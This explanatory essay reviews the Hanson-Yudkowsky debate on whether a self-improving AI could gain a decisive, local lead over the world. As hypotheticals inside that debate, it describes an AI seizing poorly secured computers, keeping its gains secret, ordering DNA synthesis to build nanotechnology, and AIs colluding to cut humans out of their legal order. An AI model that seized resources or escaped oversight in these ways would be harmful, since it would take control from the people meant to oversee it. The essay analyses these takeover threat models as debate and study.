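# Could a single AI team gain a decisive lead through self-improvement?

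## Why did Yudkowsky expect one small system to outthink humanity?

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who then wrote for the same blog, spent several weeks arguing about whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that nobody else could keep up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the comments they left on each other's. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's sound effect for one AI shooting up far above everything around it. His scenario is also called "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team discovers a missing insight into how intelligence works and writes a program good enough to do AI research. The program improves its own design, the improved version is better at finding improvements, and within weeks or less it can outthink the rest of humanity.

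Yudkowsky built on an older idea, that a machine could design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and would be the last invention people need ever make. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) examined how much a mind gains by using its improvements to improve itself further, a question Good had skipped. The answer determines how fast the mind improves, but Yudkowsky needed further arguments for the claim that the gains would stay with one machine.

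### The first replicator

Yudkowsky started from the origin of life. In "The First World Takeover", one of his posts in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, he described the first nine billion years after the Big Bang as a time without any cumulative search. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not pass on their advantages to later stars. Then a molecule began to copy itself. If that molecule had one chance in 10³⁰ of forming by accident and then made ten billion copies, he wrote, the odds of encountering its pattern would rise to one in 10²⁰. He thought it mattered more that some copies contained errors, a few of those errors made better copiers, and the better copiers produced variations of their own.

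Any mountain on the young Earth probably outweighed all the replicators together, but the difference in mass didn't matter. Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine replacing the first few tons of replicators with a few dozen modern cells. Life would weigh less but would have advanced by billions of years. If that carries over to AI, headcount, money and hardware are poor guides to who wins once one contestant has a better way of searching. He also noted that the first replicator, from which every living thing descends, had no partners to trade with.

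Hanson accepted the history, but how it applies to AI is less clear. A new AI would arrive in a world where billions of people, their companies and their software already search for improvements and copy one another, rather than in a lifeless one.

### Rewriting the improver

Yudkowsky next distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection improves wolves, but wolves do almost nothing to improve natural selection. The few exceptions are cells, DNA, and sex. Sex, for example, changed the process itself by recombining genes. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", a June 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, he remarked that any smart programmer would think of such tricks in the first ten minutes, yet each opened a new era of life. He saw the same pattern in human history, where writing and science changed how people use their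 brains but left them with the same cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers.

An AI that fully understood its own source code would have no such untouched layer, apart from the machine code and the laws of physics underneath. This is why he refused to treat self-improvement as another case of people using better tools. A tool raises the output of a mind without making it smarter, whereas a smarter mind can design a successor that is even better at designing minds. But he thought a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, any more than a chimpanzee would from permission to redesign its brain. He also thought an invention that changed the brain only slightly, such as a series of drugs worth five IQ points each, might bring the world economy's doubling time to about seven years, which would be rapid growth but not an explosion.

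Hanson tested the theory against the past. If changes to the improver matter most, the biggest accelerations in history should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from 3.8 to 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two fitted the theory. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each sped up growth by a similar factor, but on Yudkowsky's account the arrival of humans should have had a far larger effect than the other two. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farming much. Hanson added that being able to change one's own design does not mean knowing how to change it well.

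Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to derive such predictions and that the true relation was messier. He said farming led to surpluses and cities, which led to specialists and writing. This answer protects his theory from the objection but leaves it with less evidence. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to the improver to bring a speedup if past speedups do not line up with such changes. Yudkowsky therefore has to argue from the mechanism itself.

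### Why earlier loops ran down

Programs that improve programs already existed in 2008, but none had set off runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought he could explain why. His simplest case was the optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code. A programmer can run it on itself. Suppose the result is 20% faster and uses the extra time to look for more speedups. If gains are proportional to the time spent, which is a generous assumption, the next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after that is 24.8% faster. Each gain is a fifth of the previous one, so the total speedup never exceeds 25%.

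Yudkowsky also considered EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its rules, and became champion of a space-war game called *Traveller* without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought it was more recursive than either people or natural selection. Yet it stopped improving, even with Lenat pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole class of problems easy to solve.

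Hanson had offered Douglas Engelbart as a counterexample. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools, but the team never gained a decisive lead. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse can't design better mice, so people still did most of the work. The outcome might have been different, he said, if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point. He estimated the advantage of Engelbart's tools at about 10%, and Hanson asked whether he really believed that a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one without a computer. Yudkowsky then narrowed his claim, saying that only the part of the gain that goes back into making better tools counts.

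Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) illustrates the same distinction with money. A man who buys one bond and spends the interest has a slightly higher income permanently, while one who keeps reinvesting the interest gets exponential growth. Yudkowsky then compared real chip engineers with imaginary ones. Real engineers use computers at work, and he guessed that giving them machines ten years older or newer would change the usual eighteen-month doubling time for computing power by about a month. The imaginary engineers are software running on the chips they design. Their first doubling takes eighteen months, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into three years, though physical limits would stop the process sooner. Yudkowsky called the example unrealistic, but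 also too conservative, because the engineers get faster without getting smarter.

Readers challenged the guess about the real engineers. One wrote that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would simply link more of the old machines together. Nobody in the exchange had figures from inside a chip company. Hanson made the more basic objection that loops in which one factor of growth feeds the next are common, and many do not accelerate. He found the model in *Sustained Strong Recursion* "extremely stark" because it left out items that even the simplest growth models include.

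### The nuclear pile

The image people remember from the debate is a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The physicist Enrico Fermi tracked k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. On 2 December 1942, his team gradually drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the finished pile. The radiation rose and levelled off after each pull until the last, when k reached 1.0006 and the radiation kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

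Yudkowsky saw Fermi's nuclear pile as an example of a smooth process with a sharp threshold. A k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 are almost the same but lead to opposite outcomes. For a self-improving AI, the number corresponding to k is how many further improvements an average improvement sets off. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that he intended no argument by analogy, and that Fermi had understood neutrons far better than anybody understands minds. Years later, he returned to the pile in reply to people who expect a merely powerful AI to come before an overwhelming one. He wrote that there was indeed an almost critical pile, an hour before the critical one.

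Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued that once a system improves the thing that improves it, its progress should either peter out quickly or explode. Steady growth at a pace humans can follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He also admitted that no mathematics could predict in numbers the course of a takeoff, meaning an AI's rise far beyond human ability. A reader named Phil objected that, in that case, Yudkowsky could not rule out a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting the path of an asteroid. Another reader denied that there was a keyhole, since a growth rate can take any value.

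Fermi's figures show that a slow course between fizzle and explosion did exist, though it was narrow and he reached it because he was aiming for it. About 0.6% of the neutrons in a pile come late, from the further breakdown of fission products. The reaction in the Chicago pile doubled every two minutes because of these late neutrons. Without them, k would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

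For AI, the counterpart of the late neutrons is any step that takes time however clever the researcher is, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. Yudkowsky recognized this, so in his scenario for an intelligence explosion, the AI first rewrites its software and gets hold of existing servers, and needs no new factories in the early rounds. Much of the disagreement is about how capable the AI can become through those quick rounds.

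### Spare hardware and sudden jumps

Yudkowsky believed that a great deal of computing power was available to anyone who knew how to use it. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly secured computers on the internet, or earns money and rents them. If this gives it 10,000 times the computing power, but its methods are so poor that it works only ten times faster, the fifty years of work will take five. Each later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware and is more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky wrote that the brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over some five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times its original hardware in five minutes.

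Yudkowsky saw speed as a second advantage for machines. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor ran two billion steps in that time. He suspected that the brain does so much in parallel mainly to make up for being slow, and that a well-designed program on a midsize cluster of computers could therefore think faster than a person while using less total computing power than the brain. One reader called this patently false and compared the brain to a graphics processor. Later engineering supported the reader. Deep-learning systems train on large numbers of graphics chips and similar hardware, and they improved when given more of it, while nobody found a program that could do what Yudkowsky described on a modest cluster.

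Other jumps on Yudkowsky's list need no extra hardware. In a cascade, one invention happens to open the way to the next, as when repeatable trade in farm goods led to debt records, which led to writing. He expected the most important jump to come when the AI could do AI theory itself, roughly when it could write a better edition of the standard textbook. His list ended with "magic", meaning that we should expect a smarter mind to find routes its makers never imagined. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect a fast takeoff in particular, because surprises can also be obstacles.

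### Humans and other primates

Yudkowsky's best real-world evidence was the human species. By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lineages split only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of human size, and its prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. These differences are small compared with the gap in what humans and chimpanzees can do. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one human, but they cannot match one human's abilities.

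Yudkowsky drew two conclusions in *Hard Takeoff*, the first more confidently than the second. The first is that natural selection did not run into steeply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, since a few million years of ordinary selection kept producing better brains. The second is that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a machine becomes far more powerful once it has the last necessary component. He said the evolutionary record suggests this only "lightly", because five million years is long enough for many separate adaptations, and evolution cannot have built a brain that did not work until its last part was added. He also allowed that the last change may have been in motivation, with more curious individuals putting the same brainpower to new uses. In that case he would expect no sudden jump in AI, only systems that become effective at an earlier stage.

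In a June 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky also argued that the instructions for building a brain cannot be very long, so a small team might find them. The human genome has some 30,000 genes, and most of its 750 megabytes looked to him like repetition and junk. Biologically minded readers replied that much of the supposed junk controls when and where genes are active. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a post that grew out of a partial transcript of the debate, disputed a few of his other remarks about the brain.

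The most serious objection to the primate argument is that human abilities come mostly from culture. A human who grew up with no language and no teachers would not invent much. On this view, people have a somewhat enlarged but ordinary primate brain, and their real advantage is that they can pass on what they learn, so each generation starts where the last one stopped. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, argued similarly under *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the genes behind the human brain have hardly changed in recent times, while culture and machines keep adding to what people can do. Yudkowsky came close to the same view. "Surprised by Brains", in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, is a dialogue set before human history, in which a Believer predicts great things of the new talking apes because many brains will build on each other's efforts, and the ideas will accumulate, "not the brains".

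Yudkowsky partly answered this by pointing out that chimpanzees who live among people do not learn science, however patiently anyone explains it, so some change in the brain must have come first. That seems right, but it shows only that the change was necessary, not that it would have been enough for an individual without a society to learn from. Evolution also did not select for science or engineering, and human talent for them may have been a late by-product. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system useful, and they would probably notice and exploit half-formed abilities that evolution left undeveloped.

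The culture account weakens the case for a lone winner more than the case for a fast takeoff. An AI can read what humanity has written instead of slowly accumulating that knowledge again, and once one copy has learned something, its developers can duplicate it. But rival systems can read the same writing. If accumulated knowledge makes up most of intelligence, no single design insight would put one system as far ahead of the others as humans are ahead of chimpanzees.

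### Why the gains would stay local

In a comment on "Surprised by Brains", Hanson asked what would stop an AI's discoveries from spreading as human ideas do. Chimpanzees could not acquire the innovations of early humans, he wrote, because genes do not cross between species. But people pick up one another's ideas through imitation and talk, and this had limited the lead of whoever had them first. Yudkowsky replied that the AI's discoveries would be changes to the machinery of thought, and that a person cannot install a ready-made, improved cortical algorithm. This explains why humans would fall behind, but not why a second AI would, since it might well install the algorithm. Hanson immediately asked about that case.

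Yudkowsky gave other reasons in the comments that he and Hanson reprinted. In a discussion of brain emulations (software copies of human brains), he argued that whoever owns the cheapest digital researchers gets the cheapest research and can use it to make them cheaper still. Hanson countered that a firm that keeps its researchers to itself gives up what it could earn by renting them out, so its advantage is smaller than it looks. Yudkowsky also pointed to software companies that sell a service without ever showing anyone the code. He argued that projects with different aims have less reason to share with each other than Engelbart had to share with his fellow scientists, and that an AI that had seized the world's badly defended computers could hold them against later arrivals.

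He also doubted that a greater number of minds would make up for the difference. *Hard Takeoff* argues that a thousand scientists who read all the papers in a field and talk to one another are no match for one mind that has read them all and can connect their contents directly, because people can convey so little to each other in words. It adds that if many small brains were better than one large one, evolution would have given people four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other. A reader remarked that evolution had no smooth path to a four-headed human, but did not reject the argument and thought two chimpanzee brain hemispheres arguing with each other a less absurd example. The point about words is stronger, but it applies to groups of humans, and several AI systems might exchange far more than words.

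Nearly all of these reasons depend on speed. A program can pass everyone else before a rival copies its code if it needs a week to do so, but not if it needs ten years. The case for a local takeoff, one that stays within a single project, therefore depends on how large the returns on self-improvement are, which is uncertain, and Yudkowsky addressed that question next.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

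In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this the question of the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra thinking a mind gets back when it puts effort into larger brains, faster brains or better brain designs. He laid out three cases, which correspond to a k below 1, slightly above 1 and far above 1.

In the "fizzle", results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. With base-10 logarithms, a thousand units of work produce three units of improvement. If the AI adds those three to its thousand and tries again, it gets 3.001, and the process is over. Millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. In the "combustion", AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson, noting that Hanson had not confirmed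 it, and cited Hanson's prediction of an economy that doubles in between a month and a year. The "explosion" is the basement scenario in more detail. The first AI with lasting returns rewrites its code, acquires servers, and becomes intelligent enough to design proteins. It e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, uses the results to build molecular machinery, and soon makes its own processors.

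Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as one would expect if each further gain in intelligence were many times harder than the last. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". *New report*, the online outline introducing his paper, lists the main complications. Selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the same period, which would hide some diminishing returns. A step's difficulty almost certainly differs between evolution, human engineers and an AI. And people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so its evolution here is weak evidence that it is easy. With these corrections, the human record still counts against the most pessimistic curves, but it is not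 enough to distinguish a combustion from an explosion.

Yudkowsky used chess as an example of returns that depend on the method. A program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in rank. Human players seem to make steady gains from steady study, as Michael Vassar had observed in the comments on an earlier post. Yudkowsky found this natural because, as he explained in *Hard Takeoff*, IBM's Deep Blue searched the raw tree of moves, while Garry Kasparov searched the regularities of the game. Returns that look hopeless for a crude method may therefore look quite different for a better one. His paper also discussed Kasparov's victory over "the World", a large crowd of opponents, which fits Yudkowsky's doubts about how well many minds combine.

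Chess is a favorable example, however, because its rules never change and a player can test an idea immediately by playing on. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* commented that an AI would have to test its new hypotheses about the world, and that a test can require something like the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. AI research falls between these cases, since its experiments run on computers but can still be long and expensive. Yudkowsky did not claim to have settled the matter. He asked each side to write down its curve and say which past observations would refute it.

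### What he changed later

In September 2021 Yudkowsky said that a system well above von Neumann's level would clearly be able to improve itself to superintelligence. He thought von Neumann himself could very likely do it if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself. Yudkowsky was less sure about lower levels of ability, but he thought somewhat less gifted people might manage it too, and that an AI built from parts that are easier to test might start improving itself while still in some ways less intelligent than a human.

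He also separated two claims that the basement story had combined. He was almost certain that a sufficiently capable system can improve itself without help. He had no firm view about how far developers could get before that stage just by training for longer or on more hardware, though the gains might be large. He conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He concluded that reality may turn out more extreme than the part of his case he was sure of.

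But if generality comes from long training on a great deal of hardware, a small team with a clever idea is no longer the obvious place for it to appear. In 2008, a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* wrote that the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well tuned by people. The mind itself would be a vast mass of learned numbers, which the AI would find hard to understand and harder to rearrange. Deep-learning systems are built much like that. The commenter granted that an AI could still design a better successor. But somebody then has to train the successor, so each round of improvement takes as long and costs as much as the training does.

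## Why does Hanson say no single team can do all the work?

Hanson accepts that machines will probably come to do nearly all mental work better than people, and that the world economy may then grow much faster. He doubts that the gains would be concentrated in one team. A project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could take over the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined, and he has been asking since 2008 what would let it do that.

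### The UberTool business plan

Hanson's best-known version of the objection involves an invented company and appears in "Fund UberTool?", a post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume. The post starts with how people use tools to improve other tools. Tools of type A may help improve type B, which help improve type C, which help improve type A. When such a cycle is short and its links are strong, all its tools can improve together quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and by his count no more than three in human history were big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

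He then asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a business plan from UberTool Corp. The company has picked a set of tools that improve one another and wants millions to fund an intense burst of improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements private, for its own developers to use, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even that chance.

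UberTool has everything in Yudkowsky's basement story except the AI, so anyone who dismisses the company but believes the story has to explain what the AI adds. Yudkowsky answered that the company's invention would need to be on the scale of animal brains or human brains. He thought farming, which Hanson counted among the great transitions, set too low a standard. But if an invention did look much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect a smaller effect from it.

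Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who set out his plan for computer tools in 1962. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had a skilled team and understood how computers could help improve computers years before almost anyone else. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He therefore doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software.

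Engelbart is only one case, and he never claimed his team could take over anything. Hanson's wider historical claim is more useful. He wrote that small teams have sometimes gained sudden power, but that he could not recall one that did so by rapidly improving its own tools.

### Thousands of modules

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability over many mental tasks. Brains do these tasks with many specialized parts, or modules, refined by evolution, and software does them with libraries of modules that programmers have built up over decades. If this is right, there is no single place where a designer could improve intelligence. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, and a far better system needs better versions of many of them. Hanson thought that even a project as large as those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could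 not produce that much innovation.

IQ test results do not show that intelligence has a master component, though they do not rule one out. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which seems to count against Hanson because it suggests a single underlying ability. He replied that the same pattern would appear even if every module varied independently. Each task uses many modules, and many tasks share some of them, so a person with a good version of a shared module does slightly better on all the tasks that use it.

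Hanson also drew on his own experience. A software module that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one, so programmers spend much of their time making new versions of old modules. During his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in the mid-1990s, he never saw one reasonable overall architecture do hugely better than another. He found that getting many details right mattered more.

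Hanson illustrated his objection to the picture of a lone inventor by imagining someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself, then stands in the town square with it and orders everyone to bow. But industry needed thousands of inventions, in thousands of places, with thousands of people to run it. The comparison explains Hanson's view well, but it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether superintelligence resembles industry or a single machine.

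Hanson gave his reasons in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of brain emulations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced the passage, in which Hanson compares the basement scenario to a comic-book villain's plot and lists fifteen arguments against it. In several about design, he argued that new proposals for AI architectures had become rare, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that brains resemble cities and ecosystems, where a mass of capable detail matters more than the overall plan. In others about research, he argued that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that most economic progress does not come from basic research, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader named Romeo Stevens complained that the works Hanson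 cited did not support such strong statements, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in "What I Think, If Not Why" that intelligence consists in being able to learn many things rather than knowing many things. He thought it comes mostly from architecture, which comes mostly from deep insights. His example was the Bayes net, a way of representing which events influence which others and how strongly. He also argued that human thought has so many visible flaws that an AI could get well past the human level just by correcting them. He saw room for at least a thousandfold speedup in the thinking part of science, because scientists spend so little of their time on the key insights and so much on red herrings and silly ideas. Hanson replied that people can see flaws in things they have no idea how to make, such as a car whose bumper is too heavy.

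Deep learning has since provided some evidence for each of them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, taught itself chess from the rules alone. A large language model picks up thousands of abilities through one general training method, without programmers writing a module for each. A small team therefore does not have to build every part by hand, which Hanson's argument seemed to require. But the method depends on plentiful hardware, which fits his claim that good ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough. Other teams can also use the method once they know it.

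In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson still maintained that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. He doubted that researchers could solve all the small, messy problems that an insect handles, even with the computing power of an insect's brain. He said that cases in which one large innovation greatly improved a whole system's performance could change his mind, as could signs of an important architectural difference between the brains of humans and other primates.

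### How much better would one team have to be?

Hanson put his question most directly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, describes a machine that rises from the level of one human to the combined level of all humanity. Bostrom thought this would more likely take minutes to years than decades, and he expected a single project to end up ahead of all others unless a large collaboration formed beforehand. His graph of the rise shows the levels for one human and for humanity as flat lines. Hanson pointed out that the human level includes all the software a person can buy, so the flat lines imply that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve in the meantime.

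The rest of the world is also trying to innovate. Hanson accepted that better software helps people write more software and design better hardware. But if this feedback works nearly as well outside a team as inside it, everyone speeds up and the team gains little on the others. A single team could therefore gain a decisive lead only if the feedback were much stronger inside that team than anywhere else.

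How much more productive a team must be to match the rest of the world depends on its share of the world's research effort. Suppose that a unit of research effort counts the same wherever people spend it, that the results add up, and that everyone outside the team pools what they learn. A team with a share s of the effort then matches everyone else if each unit of its effort is (1 − s)/s times as productive as theirs. That is 99 times for a team with 1% of the effort, 9 times for one with 10%, and 3 times for one with 25%. A team with half the effort matches the rest without being any more productive.

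A team's share of the work depends on what is counted. Hanson was considering all the world's innovation, and any AI team is tiny by comparison. A leading company's share of AI research is far larger, and that may be the share that matters if AI research drives everything else.

The assumption that effort adds up probably favors the crowd, because separate teams repeat one another's work. The assumption that outsiders pool their results matters even more. If the other 99% of effort were split among 99 equal teams that shared nothing, a team with 1% would pull ahead as soon as it was slightly more productive than the best of them. A team that keeps its own results secret can also use what others publish. If all the others share everything, a secretive team with 25% of the effort can build on 100 units of progress for every 75 its rivals can use. This gives it a third more to work with, even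 if its researchers are no better. With 1% of the effort, its advantage is only about 1%.

Keeping up with the world would also be only the first step in a takeover. "AI Go Foom" summarizes Yudkowsky's case as Hanson understood it, and ends with the claim that the faster grower eventually wins, however far behind it starts. But in "What Core Argument?", Hanson guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to world-conquering. To do that in a week, it would have to double roughly every three hours. He was thinking of growth in capacity, meaning something like economic output. There are about ten billion humans, so an AI able to overpower them all should be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person, and it would start out far less capable than one person.

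Yudkowsky did not accept the figure. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude (about seven to twenty doublings) before it had molecular nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. He said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years might be hard but was "hardly unheard-of". Their estimates differed so much partly because Hanson measured capacity against the output of the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected one technology to make most of that output irrelevant.

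In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson used history to make a starting estimate of how likely self-improving AI is to cause a sudden jump in growth. He granted that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be new. But over the last few million years, dozens of influences on growth had appeared, disappeared, or changed in importance, and only three times did overall growth jump suddenly and stay high. He concluded that one more influence is unlikely to cause another jump unless there is a special reason to expect it from this one. He also thought that the three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that each spread its gains more evenly than the one before. Yudkowsky had complained that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Hanson called his estimate useful but weak, which seems fair because it rests on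 only three events.

Hanson has also argued that a local explosion needs an advance that is very large, improves many abilities at once, and stays secret within one project for a long time. Advances with any one of these properties are rare, and advances with all three should be rarer still. But the combination is more likely than the separate odds suggest, because a team that finds a large and broadly useful advance has more reason than usual to hide it.

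### The price of staying apart

Hanson's point that a secretive firm gives up income applies to any improvement, since sales usually pay for further work. A team that works in isolation also loses suppliers who would improve its inputs and customers who would find faults in its products.

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide when competitors start with unequal resources, when past wins help a firm win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrow when firms share standards, learn about each other's work, or need each other's products, because a winner that buys from its rivals makes them richer too. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added another, the speed at which a competitor can turn its output back into an input. He thought this explained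 why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why AIs would have more of this advantage than human teams with tools.

In "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?", Hanson suggested that AIs might buy and sell parts of their minds. Yudkowsky objected that economic models leave out an AI's ability to expand its brain onto more hardware and redesign its own software. Hanson replied that both are improvements to mind parts, and that economists have many models of how firms improve and sell products. If an AI can buy a better memory or planning system from a specialist, it does not need to invent one, and neither do its competitors.

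Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, turned this into a condition. Self-improvement can produce a single winner only if it is fast and also faster than any other way for an AI to get better. If an AI could improve more quickly by working for others and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on that of the wider economy. And if projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI as soon as doing so is profitable.

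Hoffman then worked out how an AI should divide its effort when it can buy hardware but has to write its own software. Let S be the quality of its software and H the amount of its hardware, and suppose its intelligence rises with S^α × H^β, where α and β describe how much each contributes. The AI devotes a fraction A of its effort to its software and the remaining 1 − A to earning money for hardware. Over a long period, S grows in proportion to A and H in proportion to 1 − A, so the best A is the one that maximizes A^α × (1 − A)^β, which is A = α/(α + β).

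If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on itself and half on paid work. The product A × (1 − A) is then 0.25, compared with 0.09 if it spent 90% of the same total effort on its own code. The even split is still best when hardware gets cheaper or the AI's work pays better, because such changes multiply the amount of hardware by the same factor whatever the split. If software matters nine times as much as hardware (α is 9 and β is 1), the AI should spend 90% of its effort on its software, and the result looks much more like the basement story.

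The model therefore does not rule out a lone winner. Hanson expected an AI to buy software improvements, but the model assumes it cannot, so the leading project may build up a large private advantage while it trades. Hoffman also considered a project that borrows. If investors provide enough money to pay for the hardware, the AI can spend all its time improving its own code. UberTool could do the same if it found backers willing to wait. Isolation would then be less of a disadvantage for a well-funded team than Hanson's argument suggests, though the team would still depend on the companies that make its hardware.

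### Can a team replace the outside world?

Hanson thinks the outside world matters because it has far more innovators than any one team. But a team with an AI that can do research can make its own innovators. In the arithmetic above, a team with 1% of the world's effort could match the other 99% by adding AI researchers equal to 98 times its present workforce, even if none were better than a human. If every team adds AI researchers in the same proportion, though, the first team still has 1%. It gains on the others only if its AI researchers are better or cheaper than theirs, or if it has more computers to run them on.

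Copies of one AI might also work together better than separate companies do. Hanson has argued that the spread of innovations usually matters more for growth than their invention. A discovery made in one part of a single large AI could reach all the others almost at once, without patents, training courses or salesmen, so his own account of growth somewhat supports the idea of one fast-growing system. But rival AIs could also exchange discoveries quickly if their owners let them.

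A private workforce is less able to replace users. Engelbart's successors learned from millions of people who tried their products in offices and homes, and a team of AIs working in secret would miss most of that feedback. The team would lose the least when its product is AI research, because it is its own user. It would lose more with drugs, factories or weapons, because it has to find out how its ideas work in places it does not control.

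The parts of an AI may also be harder to trade than Hanson expected. Yudkowsky added to the list in "Friendliness Factors" that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance, and that this works against shared standards. Hanson's own description of software supports Yudkowsky, because if modules are fragile and depend on their surroundings, a module from one mind may be useless in another. It is also hard to separate one ability from the rest of a deep-learning system's learned numbers and sell it.

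As Yudkowsky had pointed out, a company can easily sell the use of its whole system without showing anyone the code. This makes Hanson's choice between secrecy and revenue less stark. Selling access still helps rivals somewhat, since they can use the system in their own research and study its output.

Hanson's question also assumes that the world has already looked hard for good ideas. An overlooked idea would give a small team an opening. The essay *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* concedes that sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier are rare in very profitable technologies, but gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. The shipping container is a more impressive example, since ships, trucks and ports all existed before anyone organized them around a standard metal box. These examples show that a whole industry can miss something simple,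 but the discoverer may not be able to keep the benefits, because anyone who sees a suitcase with wheels can copy it.

### What Hanson concedes

Hanson still thinks progress could be very fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by someone who shares Yudkowsky's worries, quotes Hanson's forecast that the world economy will probably go through a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Hanson expects some firms and places to do much better than others, but he finds it implausible that one project would leave all the others behind.

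J Storrs Hall, an AI writer who also doubted the basement scenario, described how such a boom might start. In a comment on the passage that Muehlhauser reproduced, he compared AI to aviation. Almost nobody invested in aircraft before 1910, but once people saw that they worked, money and talent followed, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Better results attract more investment, which improves results further. This loop runs through the whole economy, and any company that can raise money can join it. In 2016 Hall thought something similar was already happening in AI.

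Yudkowsky told Hanson that he feared even a takeoff shared by many AIs, because the AIs could inspect each other's code, cooperate easily and cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson thought that economists understood fairly well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a global economy of such creatures could survive.

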